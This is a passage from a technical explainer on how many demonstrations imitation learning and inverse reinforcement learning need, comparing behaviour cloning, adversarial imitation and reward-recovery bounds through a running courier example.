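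With dense reward and a fixed allowed loss in points, a task 100 times as long needs 10,000 times as many demonstrations if the requirement grows with H², and 1,000 times as many if it grows with H^(3/2). If the allowed loss is a fixed share of the total reward, the factors are 100 for H² and 10 for H^(3/2). Rajaraman and colleagues proved in 2021 that the power of 3/2 is unavoidable in general with three or more states, though knowing that the expert is optimal can reduce it in some tasks.

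### One rule for every step

All these results apply to a learner with a separate rule for each step. For the courier's errand, that means 400 entries for each of 60 steps, or 24,000 in all. A demonstration of the courier turning the key at step 30 gives the learner no information about what to do in the same state at step 31. Hardly any practical system works like this. Engineers usually train one rule and use it at every step, which is called parameter sharing.

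Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that this makes a large difference to behaviour cloning. Their learner has a set Π of candidate policies and picks the one with the lowest *logarithmic loss*, which is the sum of log(1/π(a|s)) over every recorded state and action. This is the policy that makes the recorded actions most probable. Suppose that Π contains the expert's own policy, that the expert is deterministic, and that no run can earn more than R points. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the learner earns less than the expert by at most

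8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / n

If reward is normalised and the set of policies is fixed, behaviour cloning needs no more demonstrations for a long task than for a short one.

The proof counts whole runs that contain a disagreement with the expert, rather than single steps. Suppose the learner's action differs from the expert's at 0.1% of steps in a 1,000-step task. If the errors are independent, about 63% of runs contain at least one. But a learner that gets one run in a thousand entirely wrong and the rest entirely right has the same error rate. With dense reward, the learner with independent errors might lose 368 points on average, while the other loses at most 1. Because both have the same error rate per step, an analysis based on that rate has to allow for the worse case.

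When all the candidate policies are deterministic, one that disagrees with the expert somewhere in 1% of runs has a 0.99^1,000 chance, or about 0.004%, of matching all of 1,000 demonstrations. More generally, a candidate that disagrees in a share q of runs matches all n demonstrations with probability at most e^(−qn). With |Π| candidates, the demonstrations will therefore probably rule out every one with q much above log|Π|/n. The learner loses at most R points in a run with a disagreement and nothing in the others. Disagreements can be counted in either the expert's runs or the learner's, because the two are identical until the first disagreement.

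The table shows four cases set out by Foster and colleagues. Each entry is the order of the loss after n demonstrations from a deterministic expert. C is log|Π|, and C₁ is the logarithm of the largest number of candidate rules for any single step.

| Behaviour cloning | One rule for every step | A separate rule for each step |
|---|---|---|
| Total reward at most R | RC / n | HRC₁ / n |
| Dense reward (R = H) | HC / n | H²C₁ / n |

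The earlier H² results are consistent with this because Rajaraman and colleagues studied dense reward and separate rules, the bottom right cell. One factor of H comes from the larger total reward and the other from having H rules to learn. If 10 demonstrations are enough for the 60-step errand, the 600-step version needs 10 in the top left cell, 100 in the top right or bottom left, and 1,000 in the bottom right to keep the same loss in points.

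A requirement that doesn't grow with the length of the task can still be large. If the courier's learner considers every table that assigns one of five actions to each of 400 states, there are 5^400 candidates, and log|Π| is about 644. With total reward capped at 1, a permitted loss of 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 52,000 demonstrations, whatever the length of the errand. If each of 60 steps has its own table, the number rises to about 3.1 million. With only 10,000 candidates, about 1,000 demonstrations are enough.

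Foster and colleagues also proved that the bottom left entry can't be improved without further assumptions. Even with two states, two actions and two candidate policies, any imitation method may lose on the order of H/n points under dense reward. This includes methods that are given a model of the environment or can query the expert.

Experts who sometimes choose at random are harder to copy. The loss under dense reward can then be of order H√(C/n), so keeping it to a fixed number of points ε takes about H²C/ε² demonstrations, even when a single rule covers every step. Foster and colleagues proved that this quadratic growth is unavoidable in the worst case. It resembles the growth in Abbeel and Ng's formula and disappears in the same way when ε is a fixed share of H. A follow-up, *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026), proves that when noise corrupts the expert's feedback, a requirement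 that grows in proportion to H can be necessary even if the learner may consult the expert while it practises.

The assumption that Π contains the expert's policy is probably the weakest point when applying this theory to real tasks. Foster and colleagues' experiments with cloning met the assumption, and the results fitted the prediction. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) studies tasks where part of the state is hidden, and there cloning got markedly worse as the horizon grew. The paper suggests that misspecification, meaning that no candidate policy matches the expert, may be a more fundamental cause than a shortage of demonstrations. If so, the learner will keep making errors at some rate however many demonstrations it sees.

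Continuous actions cause a related difficulty. A learned steering angle is always slightly off, so counting the runs in which learner and expert agree exactly makes little sense. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) sketches an argument that some dependence on task length may be unavoidable when actions are continuous. Training on the expert's runs guarantees accuracy only near those runs, and small errors can carry the learner away from them.

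### When the reward is simpler than the policy

If cloning can already keep the number of demonstrations from growing with task length, IRL needs some other way to reduce that number. Li, Zhou and Zhang (2025) put earlier results for cloning and adversarial imitation on the same scale in *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning*, with the total reward of a run capped at 1. They also added their own adversarial algorithm, MB-AIL, which learns the transition rule from its practice.

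The table below gives some of their figures for the number of demonstrations needed to come within ε of the expert, omitting constants and logarithmic factors. ℛ is the set of candidate rewards, and D is log|ℛ|. C is log|Π| as before, and σ² is the variance of the expert's total reward across runs.

| Method | Setting | Demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning | Separate rule for each step, deterministic expert | H × number of states / ε |
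| Adversarial (MB-TAIL) | Separate rule for each step, deterministic expert | √H × number of states / ε |
| Cloning, logarithmic loss | Any set of policies, deterministic expert | C / ε |
| Cloning, logarithmic loss | Any set of policies, random expert | σ²C / ε² |
| Adversarial (OPT-AIL) | Any set of rewards, random expert | D / ε² |
| Adversarial (MB-AIL) | Any set of rewards, random expert | σ²D / ε² |

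In the first two rows, the number of demonstrations needed grows with √H for adversarial imitation, rather than with H. This is the same improvement as from H² to H^(3/2), but in normalised reward. In the other rows, H doesn't appear for either approach, unless C or D depends on it because the learner considers a separate policy or reward for each step. With one policy and one reward for the whole task, IRL has no advantage in Li and colleagues' comparison in how the number of demonstrations grows with task length.

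The advantage comes from replacing C with D. A cloning learner uses the demonstrations to choose among policies, while an adversarial imitation learner uses them only to choose among rewards and finds the policy that suits each reward through practice. Li and colleagues point out that if there is only one candidate reward, the learner needs no demonstrations and the problem becomes ordinary reinforcement learning.

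If each of the two numbers in the courier's reward can have 100 values, there are 10,000 candidate rewards and D is about 9. For cloning with an unrestricted table, C is about 644, so IRL has roughly one seventieth as much to learn from the expert.

The comparison reverses if the reward isn't simple. Suppose the engineer allows a separate reward for each of the 2,000 state-action pairs, again with 100 possible values. D is then about 9,200, fourteen times as large as C. Many of these rewards lead to the same policy, so telling them apart doesn't help match the expert. A neural network that can represent almost any reward may also lose the advantage of a simple reward. If the engineer restricts the candidate rewards to save demonstrations, the bound applies only if the true reward is among them.

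Randomness also affects the two approaches differently. If the expert is deterministic but the world is random, cloning needs about C/ε demonstrations, while the bound for MB-AIL is σ²D/ε². One demonstration shows a cloning learner what the expert does in a given state, but a learner that matches totals also copies the chance variation in the demonstrations, and needs many of them to average it out. When neither the expert nor the world is random, the MB-AIL bound improves to D/ε.

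These differences can outweigh the gain from a simple reward if the learner has to be very accurate. In the errand with the two-number reward, σ² is at most ¼ when totals lie between 0 and 1. With σ² at ¼, the formulas give about 6,400 demonstrations for cloning and 230 for MB-AIL at ε = 0.1, but about 640,000 and 2.3 million at ε = 0.001. The formulas leave out constants that could greatly change the ε at which both methods need the same number of demonstrations, but cloning needs fewer once ε is small enough, if the expert is deterministic and the world is random.

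Abbeel and Ng's formula has nearly the same form as the newest one. For a weighted sum of k features, log|ℛ| is roughly proportional to k, and for a loss that is a share c of the total, their formula gives about k/c² demonstrations. So in 2004 an IRL method already had a guarantee in which the number of demonstrations didn't grow with H, provided the loss was a share of the total. Li and colleagues add the variance, which lowers the requirement when the expert's runs all earn about the same, and they let the learner discover the transition rule through practice. Some of the growth with length in the bounds published between the two came from the proofs. Li and colleagues note that a 2021 analysis of an adversarial method had an extra factor of H in its count of demonstrations, which theirs removes.

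They also proved that any imitation method, with or without practice, needs at least on the order of σ²/ε² demonstrations. This bound contains neither H nor log|ℛ|, so it remains open whether the number of demonstrations must grow with the number of candidate rewards. A better power of ε may also be possible for IRL in general, since *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves faster convergence, though it measures error differently, in the reward's parameters.

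### Tasks where a wrong step shows up later

Adversarial imitation has a stronger guarantee in one class of tasks. In *Understanding Adversarial Imitation Learning in Small Sample Regime*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2022) tried to explain why these methods can learn to control a simulated walking robot for 1,000 steps from a single demonstration. They pointed out that the robot falls over if it makes a serious mistake and earns no reward after that.

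Their simplified version of this has good states and bad states. In a good state, the expert's action earns 1 point and leads to another good state. Any other action earns nothing and moves the learner permanently into the bad states. This is very close to the hard task that Rajaraman and colleagues used to show the limits of learners without a model, and cloning can lose on the order of |S|H²/n points on it, up to the maximum of H.

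Xu and colleagues analysed an adversarial method called TV-AIL. For each step of the task, it measures how often each state and action occur together in the learner's behaviour and in the demonstrations, and it minimises the sum of the absolute differences. The learner knows the transition rule. On this class of tasks, its loss is at most of order √(|S|/n), and never more than about 1 point, however long the task is. The reward is dense, so the maximum possible score is H points.

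Their two-step example has two good states, A and B, and a dead end. A run is equally likely to start in A or B. The expert's action leads to A or B with equal probability, and the other action leads to the dead end. The learner has two demonstrations, one going from A to A and the other from A to B, so it has not seen what the expert does when a run starts in B.

A cloning learner starts in B half the time and guesses wrong in half of those runs, so it loses both points in a quarter of all runs, an average loss of 0.5 points per run.

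Now let β be the probability that the TV-AIL learner takes the expert's action when it starts in B. In the first step the choice of β makes no difference. The demonstrations never start in B, so the learner's visits there count as a mismatch whatever it does. But in the second step the learner is in the dead end with probability 0.5(1−β), and the demonstrations are never there. Adding up all the differences over both steps gives

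total mismatch = 2 − β

This is smallest when β = 1, so the learner takes the expert's action in B without having seen it. The learner can work out that any other action leads to a state the expert never visits.

In a longer task, the same reasoning applies to every step except the last, which has no later step to reveal a mistake, so the loss is limited to about 1 point. Xu and colleagues checked this in a simulation with 19 good states, one bad state and a single demonstration. When they increased the task from 100 steps to 2,000, cloning's loss rose from 98.9 points to 1,998.9, while TV-AIL's rose from 0.69 to 0.71.

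A single demonstration gives a poor estimate of where the expert spends time. In the simulation, the absolute differences between the recorded and true frequencies added up to 1.89 at each step, out of a maximum of 2. Earlier proofs bounded the learner's loss by adding up these errors, which gives a bound that grows with H and is much larger than TV-AIL's actual loss. The only information the learner needs here is that the expert never falls, so it can do without accurate frequencies.

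The conditions for this result are strict. The expert's action must give every good state some chance of coming next, which isn't true for a walking robot because it can't move from one posture to any other in a single step. Any wrong action must also put the learner in a bad state immediately and permanently. Xu and colleagues discuss some ways to relax these conditions, such as allowing several good actions, but the relaxed versions still rely on bad states that the learner can reach and can't leave.

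They also constructed a class of tasks in which the method's loss does grow with length. In these tasks, the learner stays in its starting state whatever it does. Only the expert's action earns a point, but a wrong action has no later effect that could reveal it. Suppose there are two equally likely starting states, but by chance four out of ten demonstrations begin in the first and six in the second. TV-AIL's target frequency for the expert's action in the first state is then 0.4, although the learner is there half the time. Taking that action on only 80% of visits matches the demonstrations exactly as well as taking it every time. A learner that settles on 80% loses an average of 0.1 points per step, or 100 points over 1,000 steps. Cloning would lose nothing, because the demonstrations show the right action in both states.

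In the worst case, the loss of TV-AIL on such tasks is of order H√(|S|/n). Xu and colleagues proved this limit only for TV-AIL, their own method. MIMIC-MD would avoid the mistake in the example because it copies the expert wherever a demonstration shows what to do. The courier's errand belongs to neither class, because a courier who takes a wrong turn arrives late at the door, which is visible in later steps, but can still walk back and deliver the parcel.

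## How many demonstrations does it take to recover the reward itself?

A learner that only has to match the expert can use any reward that leads to good behaviour. To find out what the courier wants, it has to choose between those rewards, and more demonstrations help with only some of these choices.

### Rewards that no demonstration can separate

A courier walks down a corridor H steps long to a door at the far end. The run ends at the door, and each step carries a small penalty, so shorter runs score higher. One possible reward gives 1 point at the door. Another gives 1/H for every step forward and takes away 1/H for every step backward. Under either reward, a run that reaches the door earns 1 point minus the step penalties, because a courier who goes back ten steps loses 10/H and regains it by walking forward again. Both rewards therefore rank the runs identically, and even a courier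 who makes mistakes would make the same ones under both.

The difference matters once the task changes. If a colleague takes over the parcel halfway, the courier has earned nothing under the first reward and half a point under the second.

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described the general form of this ambiguity in 1999. In *potential shaping*, an engineer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and replaces the reward r for moving from s to s′ with

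r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

In the corridor, γ is 1 and the potential is the share of the corridor the courier has covered, except at the door, where it is 0. Each step forward before the last adds 1/H. The last step adds −(H−1)/H to the 1 point at the door, so the total for that step is also 1/H.

Shaping leaves the best policy unchanged because the terms it adds cancel over a whole run. The first step adds γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀). The second adds γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁) after discounting, so the two γΦ(s₁) terms cancel. Later steps cancel in the same way, until only −Φ(s₀) remains. The courier can't change where the run starts, so shaping changes every policy's total by the same amount. If a deadline can cut the run short, the potential has to count as zero at the deadline, or the last term won't cancel.

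Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021), worked out exactly how much ambiguity is left with a Boltzmann-rational expert. They assumed that the learner knows the probability π(a|s) of every action in every state. For any list of state values v(s) that anyone cares to write down, exactly one reward produces both those values and the expert's policy:

r(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s′)]

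The temperature λ measures how random the expert's choices are. The demonstrations reveal π but give no direct information about v. Setting v to zero everywhere gives the reward that Rawat and Rust warn about, which only restates the old policy.

In the courier's errand, the reward has 2,000 entries, one for each action in each of the 400 states. The expert's probabilities for the five actions in a state must add up to 1, so they give only four independent numbers per state, or 1,600 in total. The 400 numbers still undetermined are the values of the states. Recordings of a perfectly optimal expert reveal even less, since they show which action is best but not by how much.

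### Watching the expert under different conditions

A second expert with the same reward but a different discount factor can supply the missing information about how the expert trades off present and future rewards. Suppose a courier can stay put for 0 points or take a job that earns x points now and y points at the next step, after which the run ends. With λ = 1, the log odds of taking the job are x + γy. A patient courier with γ = 0.9 takes the job at odds of 6.7 to 1, so x + 0.9y = 1.9. Many pairs satisfy this equation, including x = 1.9 and y = 0, or x = 1 and y = 1. A less patient courier with γ = 0.5 takes the job at odds of 4.5 to 1, so x + 0.5y = 1.5. Only x = 1 and y = 1 satisfies both equations.

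Cao and colleagues proved a general version of this. If two soft-optimal experts share a reward but have different discount factors or act in different environments, their behavior determines the reward up to a constant added to every entry. This requires the environments to differ enough that a shaping term that leaves behavior unchanged in one would change it in the other. The errand gives 2,000 equations in 800 unknowns, so the condition should normally hold if the actions have sufficiently varied effects.

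With a finite number of demonstrations, the size of the difference between the two conditions also matters. If the second courier had γ = 0.89 instead of 0.5, an error of 0.01 in one of the estimated log-odds would change y by 1 point, compared with 0.025 when γ = 0.5. That error is 40 times as large. Because the error in estimates of this kind shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of recordings, compensating for it takes about 1,600 times as many recordings. Cao and colleagues point to the same problem when they say that the system of equations needs to be well conditioned.

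A deadline may replace the need for a second expert. A courier with two steps left has little future to consider, so they act much like an impatient one. If the same reward applies at every step, comparing early and late behaviour in a single run can then separate present from future rewards, and Cao and colleagues give conditions under which it does. Sharing a rule across steps can therefore help with recovering the reward as well as with copying the policy.

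Their theorems don't give a number of demonstrations, because they start from policies the learner already knows.

### The bound that grows with H³

A learner can try to estimate the whole feasible reward set, meaning every reward under which the expert's behaviour is optimal, instead of choosing one reward. Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved how many samples this takes. They consider rewards that lie between −1 and 1 and may differ from step to step. The distance between two rewards is the largest difference between them for any state, action and step. An estimated set is within ε of the true one if every reward in either set is within ε of some reward in the other.

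For a task with S states and A actions, a learner that achieves this with probability at least 1 − δ needs, in the worst case, on the order of

H³SA/ε² · (log(1/δ) + S)

samples. The product SA appears because the learner has to test every action in every state, including the ones the expert avoids. An action that often leads somewhere valuable must carry a low reward of its own, or the expert would have taken it. In one of the hard cases in the proof, all actions lead to a good or a bad state with equal probability, except for a single action that leads to the good state slightly more often. The learner must find that action.

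The factor 1/ε² arises because telling apart two nearly fair coins whose biases differ by ε takes about 1/ε² flips. Two of the three factors of H have the same origin. If one outcome is worth H points more than another by the end of the run, an error of 0.01 in its probability changes the value of an action by 0.01H. Keeping this effect below ε requires probabilities accurate to about ε/H, which takes about H²/ε² samples. The third factor of H arises because the transition rule may change at every step, so the learner has H rules to estimate. If the same rule applies throughout, the bound scales with H² instead of H³.

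The last bracket combines the data needed for greater certainty with the data needed to estimate the probability that an action leads to each of the S states. Small errors in these S probabilities can add up under some reward in the set. Since the guarantee covers every reward in the set, the learner has to allow for the worst one.

Ignoring constants, the formula gives about 1.7 quadrillion samples for 400 states, 5 actions, 60 steps and ε = δ = 0.01, or 29 trillion if the transition rule never changes. A task ten times as long needs 1,000 times as many samples, or 100 times as many if the rule never changes. Relaxing the accuracy in proportion to length removed this growth for matching performance, but it doesn't here. A reward error of ε at each step can add up to a loss on the order of Hε points over a run, so a fixed ε already allows larger losses in longer tasks, and the number of samples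 still rises with H³ or H².

But the learner collects these samples by picking any state, action and step and observing where the action leads, not by watching demonstrations. A source of such samples is called a generative model, and a simulator that can start from any state would be one. The learner also sees the expert's action in the chosen state, but Metelli and colleagues state the main theorem for a learner that already knows the expert's policy, so all the samples in the count go into learning the transition rule. A learner with an exact model of the errand would need none of them, so the theorem doesn't show that the number of demonstrations must grow with H³.

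Learning what the expert does can take far less data. The feasible set depends only on which actions the expert ever takes in each state, not on how often it takes them. If the expert is known to be deterministic, one observation of its action in each state at each step is enough, or 24,000 observations for the errand. But a demonstration shows only the 60 states the courier passed through, so covering all 24,000 combinations of state and step would take at least 400 demonstrations. In practice no number would be enough, because the courier never visits most of them.

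If a learner has only recordings of the expert, and the courier never steps onto a ledge, the learner can't tell where the ledge leads. The courier might fall into the canal there, or the ledge might be safe and the courier might dislike it. These explanations require different rewards, and the learner can't decide between them without other information about the ledge. Metelli and colleagues note that even a learner that can make practice runs needs a more lenient measure of error if it can't start them wherever it likes, since some states may be almost impossible to reach.

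They know of only one earlier lower bound for IRL, and that one does count whole runs. In 2021, Abi Komanduru and Jean Honorio showed that identifying a reward in a task with S states can require on the order of S log S runs, which is about 2,400 for 400 states. Their result covers tasks with two actions and rewards that depend only on the state, where the learner picks from a finite set of rewards. The length of the task doesn't appear in that expression.

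Restricting the rewards doesn't always make the whole feasible set easier to estimate. Suppose a reward may depend only on the state, and the expert can choose between two actions. The one the expert takes leads to state B 50.1% of the time and to state C otherwise, while the other leads to each state half the time. The expert's choice then shows that B is worth at least as much as C. If the learner estimates 49.9% instead of 50.1%, it concludes the opposite. An arbitrarily small error in estimating the transition rule can therefore produce a completely different set. Metelli and colleagues note that this is a weakness of estimating feasible sets through the transition rule, and that rewards of this kind may still be learnable in other ways.

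### A faster rate for linear rewards

The requirement becomes much smaller if the learner looks for a few weights instead of a whole set of rewards. In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (May 2026), Andreas Schlaginhaufen and Maryam Kamgarpour study rewards that are a weighted sum of d known features. Here n does count whole demonstrations. The learner chooses the weights θ that minimise

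L(θ) = V*(θ) − θ·μ̂

V*(θ) is the highest value that any policy can achieve with these weights, including a bonus of β for each unit of entropy, and μ̂ is the list of average feature totals in the demonstrations. L(θ) is large when the expert's recorded total is far below V*(θ). Maximum causal entropy IRL uses this loss, and researchers call the minimisation min-max IRL.

By Gleave and Toyer's proof, this is the same as maximum likelihood, or making the expert's actions as probable as possible, if random events occur at their true rates. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives the exact difference when they don't. For any single run,

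min-max loss + luck = β × (sum of −log π(a|s) over the run)

The luck term sums, over all steps, the value of the state the courier reached minus the average value of the states the courier might have reached. Over infinitely many runs it averages to zero, so the two methods agree. In a finite sample they agree only if nothing is random. Otherwise min-max IRL can wrongly infer a preference from unlucky slips, whereas maximum likelihood uses only the probability of the courier's chosen actions.

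A different drawback of maximum likelihood is that randomness can make its loss *non-convex*, whereas the min-max loss is always convex. With a convex loss, the loss halfway between two candidate rewards is never higher than at the worse of the two, so a learner that keeps going downhill can't get trapped above the lowest point. The paper gives a two-step task with one recorded run in which the maximum-likelihood loss is 1.29 for one reward, 1.48 for another, and 1.64 halfway between them.

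In earlier guarantees for IRL, the bound on the learner's excess loss shrank in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of demonstrations, and included a factor that grew with the square of the horizon. In the new theorem, the bound shrinks in proportion to 1/n, so cutting it to a tenth takes 10 times as many demonstrations instead of 100 times as many.

In the two-corridor maximum entropy example, the courier goes left with probability 0.8, which corresponds to a weight of −0.69 on wet squares. In 100 demonstrations, the recorded share of left turns will typically be off by about 0.04. A share of 0.76 gives a weight of −0.58, and 0.84 gives −0.83. With 10,000 demonstrations, the typical error in the share falls to 0.004, which makes the weight about ten times as accurate, between −0.68 and −0.71.

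The loss improves by much more. Near the best weight, a graph of the loss looks like the bottom of a bowl, so when the error in the weight is a tenth as large, the excess loss is only a hundredth as large. Using 100 times as many demonstrations reduces the excess loss from about 0.005 to 0.00005. The older proofs bounded the loss by the size of the error in the feature totals and didn't use this curvature. To use it, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour had to prove that the curvature doesn't change too quickly from one set of weights to the next.

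The faster rate applies to how closely the learner's runs resemble the expert's and to the *square* of the error in the weights. The error itself still shrinks as 1/√n, so estimating the courier's dislike of wet squares to one more decimal place takes 100 times as many demonstrations.

### When length drops out

The main theorem says that, once n is large enough, the squared error in the weights is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most of order

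d* log(1/δ)/n + B² log²(1/δ)/(λ*n²)

The error is weighted more heavily in directions where the loss curves more sharply. B is the largest possible size of a run's feature totals, and λ* is the curvature of the loss in its flattest direction. The effective dimension, d*, measures the variation in the expert's feature totals relative to the curvature.

If some choice of the model's weights describes the expert exactly and the environment, including its starting state, is deterministic, then d* equals βd, so the leading term contains the number of weights, d, but not H. This assumes that every step uses the same weights. With separate weights for each step, d would grow in proportion to H.

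The paper also proves a matching lower bound. For large n, no method can guarantee a squared error smaller than a constant times βd/n, even if the learner already knows that the true weights lie in some tiny region. The constant in the proof is about 0.00014, so the bound shows how the error falls with n but gives no useful estimate of how many demonstrations a particular task needs.

Task length can still affect the number of demonstrations through the requirement that n be "large enough". In a deterministic environment, the threshold is of order B²d log(1/δ)/(βλ*). If every feature can add up to 1 at each step, B grows with H, so B² grows with H². In a random environment, the proof needs another factor of H², so the threshold grows with H⁴ before any change in λ*. Randomness also increases d*, because chance events add variation to the feature totals. If no weights describe the expert exactly,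 the paper's general limit on d* is B²/λ*, which may also grow with H².

A longer task can also need fewer demonstrations, if the same preference shows up repeatedly. The curvature is a sum over the steps of the run, and each step contributes according to how strongly the weights influence the expert's choice there. Extra steps that are just more corridor add nothing to the sum. But if every errand had ten forks like the one with the wet squares, 10 demonstrations would record as many choices as 100 do with a single fork, and would determine the weight about as accurately.

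The theorem requires the loss to have positive curvature in every direction, which excludes the ambiguity caused by shaping. If an engineer includes both "reaches the door" and "progress along the corridor" as features, weight can shift from one to the other without changing the courier's behaviour. The loss is flat in that direction, so the learner can at best recover the combinations of weights that affect behaviour. Leaving out one of the two features removes the problem, but then the engineer has chosen which one the courier cares about instead of inferring it from the demonstrations.

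With random transitions, using fewer demonstrations may require more computation. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour expect that maximum likelihood could avoid the increase in d*, but its loss may be non-convex. They leave open whether any method can make the best use of the demonstrations and still run in a reasonable time. The paper contains no experiments, so it is unclear how large n has to be in practice.

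### Using the reward somewhere else

Recovering a reward is most useful when the learner has to act in a different environment. Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied a learner that has expert data from one environment and non-expert data from another. The two environments share a reward but may differ in their transition rules, discount factors and temperatures. To settle the shaping ambiguity, the learner fixes in advance the average reward in each state under some reference policy. In a medical task, for instance, it might set the reward for giving no treatment.

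A learner can first estimate the reward from the expert data and then plan with it in the new environment. If the equations in the first step don't fit exactly, the second step treats the leftover error as part of the reward. Hao and colleagues instead solve the equations for both environments together, and prove that the leftover error then has no direct effect on the new environment's values, to a first approximation. Errors in the estimated transition rules remain.

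Their bound on the loss in the new environment falls with the fourth root of the amount of data, so halving the bound takes 16 times as much data. The data are measured in single transitions, not demonstrations. The main analysis assumes the expert's policy is known, and the data must also cover the parts of the environment that matter for the new policy.

They tested both approaches in a simulator of sepsis treatment with 128 states, 8 actions and episodes of 20 steps. The learner had 2,500 episodes from the original environment and 25,000 from the altered one. Solving the equations together reduced the mean squared error in the state values, which estimate how well patients would do, from 83.4 to 6.7, but the loss from following the resulting treatment policy fell only from 0.171 to 0.168.

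### Choosing where to watch

If different environments reveal different parts of a reward, a learner can need fewer demonstrations by choosing the environments in which it watches the expert. Changing an object's weight costs a robotics laboratory much less than paying a skilled operator for another demonstration. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026), which shares two authors with *Fast Rates*, gives a method for choosing environments, with a guarantee. The learner chooses from a list of possible environments, and the expert follows the same linear reward in all of them.

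As a warm-up, the learner requests demonstrations from each environment in turn. It then uses its current reward estimate to work out which combinations of weights are still uncertain and how strongly each would affect the expert's behaviour in each environment. It requests the next demonstration from the environment that would reveal the most about those uncertain combinations.

After the warm-up, the learner's largest shortfall in any environment on the list is at most of order d*d_U/n, ignoring logarithms, where n is the total number of demonstrations and d_U is the number of independent weight combinations that the environments can together reveal. If the learner kept going through the list in turn, Villin and colleagues' analysis would guarantee only d*|𝒫|/n, where |𝒫| is the number of environments. With 100 environments and 10 combinations to learn, the bound is a tenth as large when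 the learner chooses environments. In an environment that isn't on the list, any combination that none of the listed environments reveals adds error that more demonstrations don't reduce.

Task length, H, mainly affects the warm-up. The amount of information the learner must collect before the guarantee applies grows with H⁴. This bound comes from a worst-case proof, and the experiments suggest that it greatly overestimates what is needed.

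In one experiment, the learner could choose from 100 small mazes with random walls and three goals of different value. A version that skipped the warm-up did as well with 20 demonstrations as going through the mazes in turn did with 100, but the guarantee doesn't cover that version. The full method, which spent a third of its demonstrations on the warm-up, caught up after about 60.

Another experiment used randomly generated environments with 20 states and tested each learner in 1,000 environments it hadn't seen. The table shows the largest shortfall after 100 demonstrations, multiplied by 100, for different degrees of variation among the ten training environments.

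| How the learner used the demonstrations | Largest shortfall (× 100) |
|---|---|
| IRL, choosing environments without a warm-up | 12.6 |
| IRL, choosing environments after a warm-up | 13.6 |
| IRL, each environment in turn | 19.6 |
| Behaviour cloning, one environment | 20.0 |
| IRL, one environment | 24.4 |
| Generative adversarial imitation learning, one environment | 96.1 |

IRL trained on demonstrations from a single environment did worse in new environments than copying the expert's actions, although transfer is supposed to be its main advantage. The reward it found explained the expert's behaviour in the original environment but had errors that mattered only in other environments.

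In the maze experiment, the learner often requested demonstrations in mazes where walls blocked every goal. A soft-optimal expert moves at random in such a maze, from which the learner can infer that all reachable squares have the same reward.

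## What does the assumption of an optimal expert do, and what if the human is not optimal?

To infer the courier's goal from a recording of their actions, a learner needs a rule that connects goals to actions. This rule is usually the assumption that the expert acts well, but IRL methods differ in how well the expert must act.

Ng and Russell's inequalities are the strictest version of the assumption, because they require the expert's action to be the best one in every state. *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples* (Levine and Koltun, 2012) requires only that the recorded run be *locally optimal*, meaning that no small change would increase its total reward, although a completely different run might. The paper gives the example of a skilled driver who takes every turn perfectly but follows a poor route. Its method compares the recorded run only with runs very close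 to it. It looks for a reward under which the total peaks at the recorded run, barely changing right at the run and falling steeply around it.

This learner learns nothing from the choice of route, good or bad, so a bad choice can't mislead it. If the courier always picks the better of two corridors, the learner finds out how the courier likes to walk down a corridor, but not which corridor is better. The method also works only for tasks with continuous actions and no randomness.

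Maximum entropy and Bayesian IRL both assume some version of the Boltzmann-rational expert, who makes mistakes but seldom costly ones.

Abbeel and Ng assume that the expert is trying to maximise a weighted sum of features, "without necessarily succeeding", so the expert doesn't need to be good at the task. But their guarantee only compares the learner with the expert. If the expert is a courier who wastes ten steps on every errand, the learner is only guaranteed to do about as well as that courier.

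The guarantee does depend on the form of the reward. Suppose the true reward differs from the best weighted sum by up to 0.01 in each state. At each step, this difference can add up to 0.01 to the expert's reward and take up to 0.01 from the learner's, so over an effective horizon of 100 steps the learner can fall up to 2 points further behind the expert.

### Long runs are rarely flawless

An expert who picks the best action 99% of the time makes no mistakes in 37% of 100-step runs and 0.7% of 500-step runs. The chance that twenty 100-step demonstrations are all flawless is about one in 500 million.

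If the learner assumes that the expert is optimal, a single mistake in the demonstrations can badly mislead it. In the earlier world with a hallway and a doorstep, an expert who always chose the doorstep showed that the doorstep's reward was at least as high as the hallway's. Suppose the recordings also contain one mistaken step into the hallway. An optimal expert would take both actions only if they were equally good, so the learner concludes that the two rewards are equal and no longer has any evidence that the expert prefers the doorstep.

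More demonstrations make this problem worse. A courier who occasionally tries every action in every state can be strictly optimal only if all policies are equally good, for example if the reward is zero everywhere. Longer recordings contain more slips, so fewer of them are needed to rule out every other kind of reward. Engineers can avoid this by adding slack to the inequalities, as Nathan Ratliff and colleagues did in 2006. The learner then looks for a reward under which the expert falls short of optimal by as little as possible.

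The Boltzmann model, by contrast, allows for slips. If the courier takes the right action 99% of the time and each of four wrong actions 0.25% of the time, the right action is 396 times as likely as any one wrong action. At a temperature of 1, the learner infers that each wrong action is worth about 6 points less than the right one. The same calculation works for a task of 60 steps or 6,000, and more recordings make the estimate more accurate.

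Treating the human as noisily optimal works only if people make worse mistakes less often. Suppose a courier stumbles off a ledge 1% of the time, whatever lies below, and the true penalty for falling into the canal is 1,000 points. The odds of staying on the ledge are 99 to 1, so the learner infers a penalty of ln 99, or about 4.6 points.

### What perfection buys

Abbeel and Ng's guarantee does not require an optimal expert, but having one can reduce the number of demonstrations a learner needs. Rajaraman and colleagues proved this in 2021 for some tasks in which the learner knows the transition rule.

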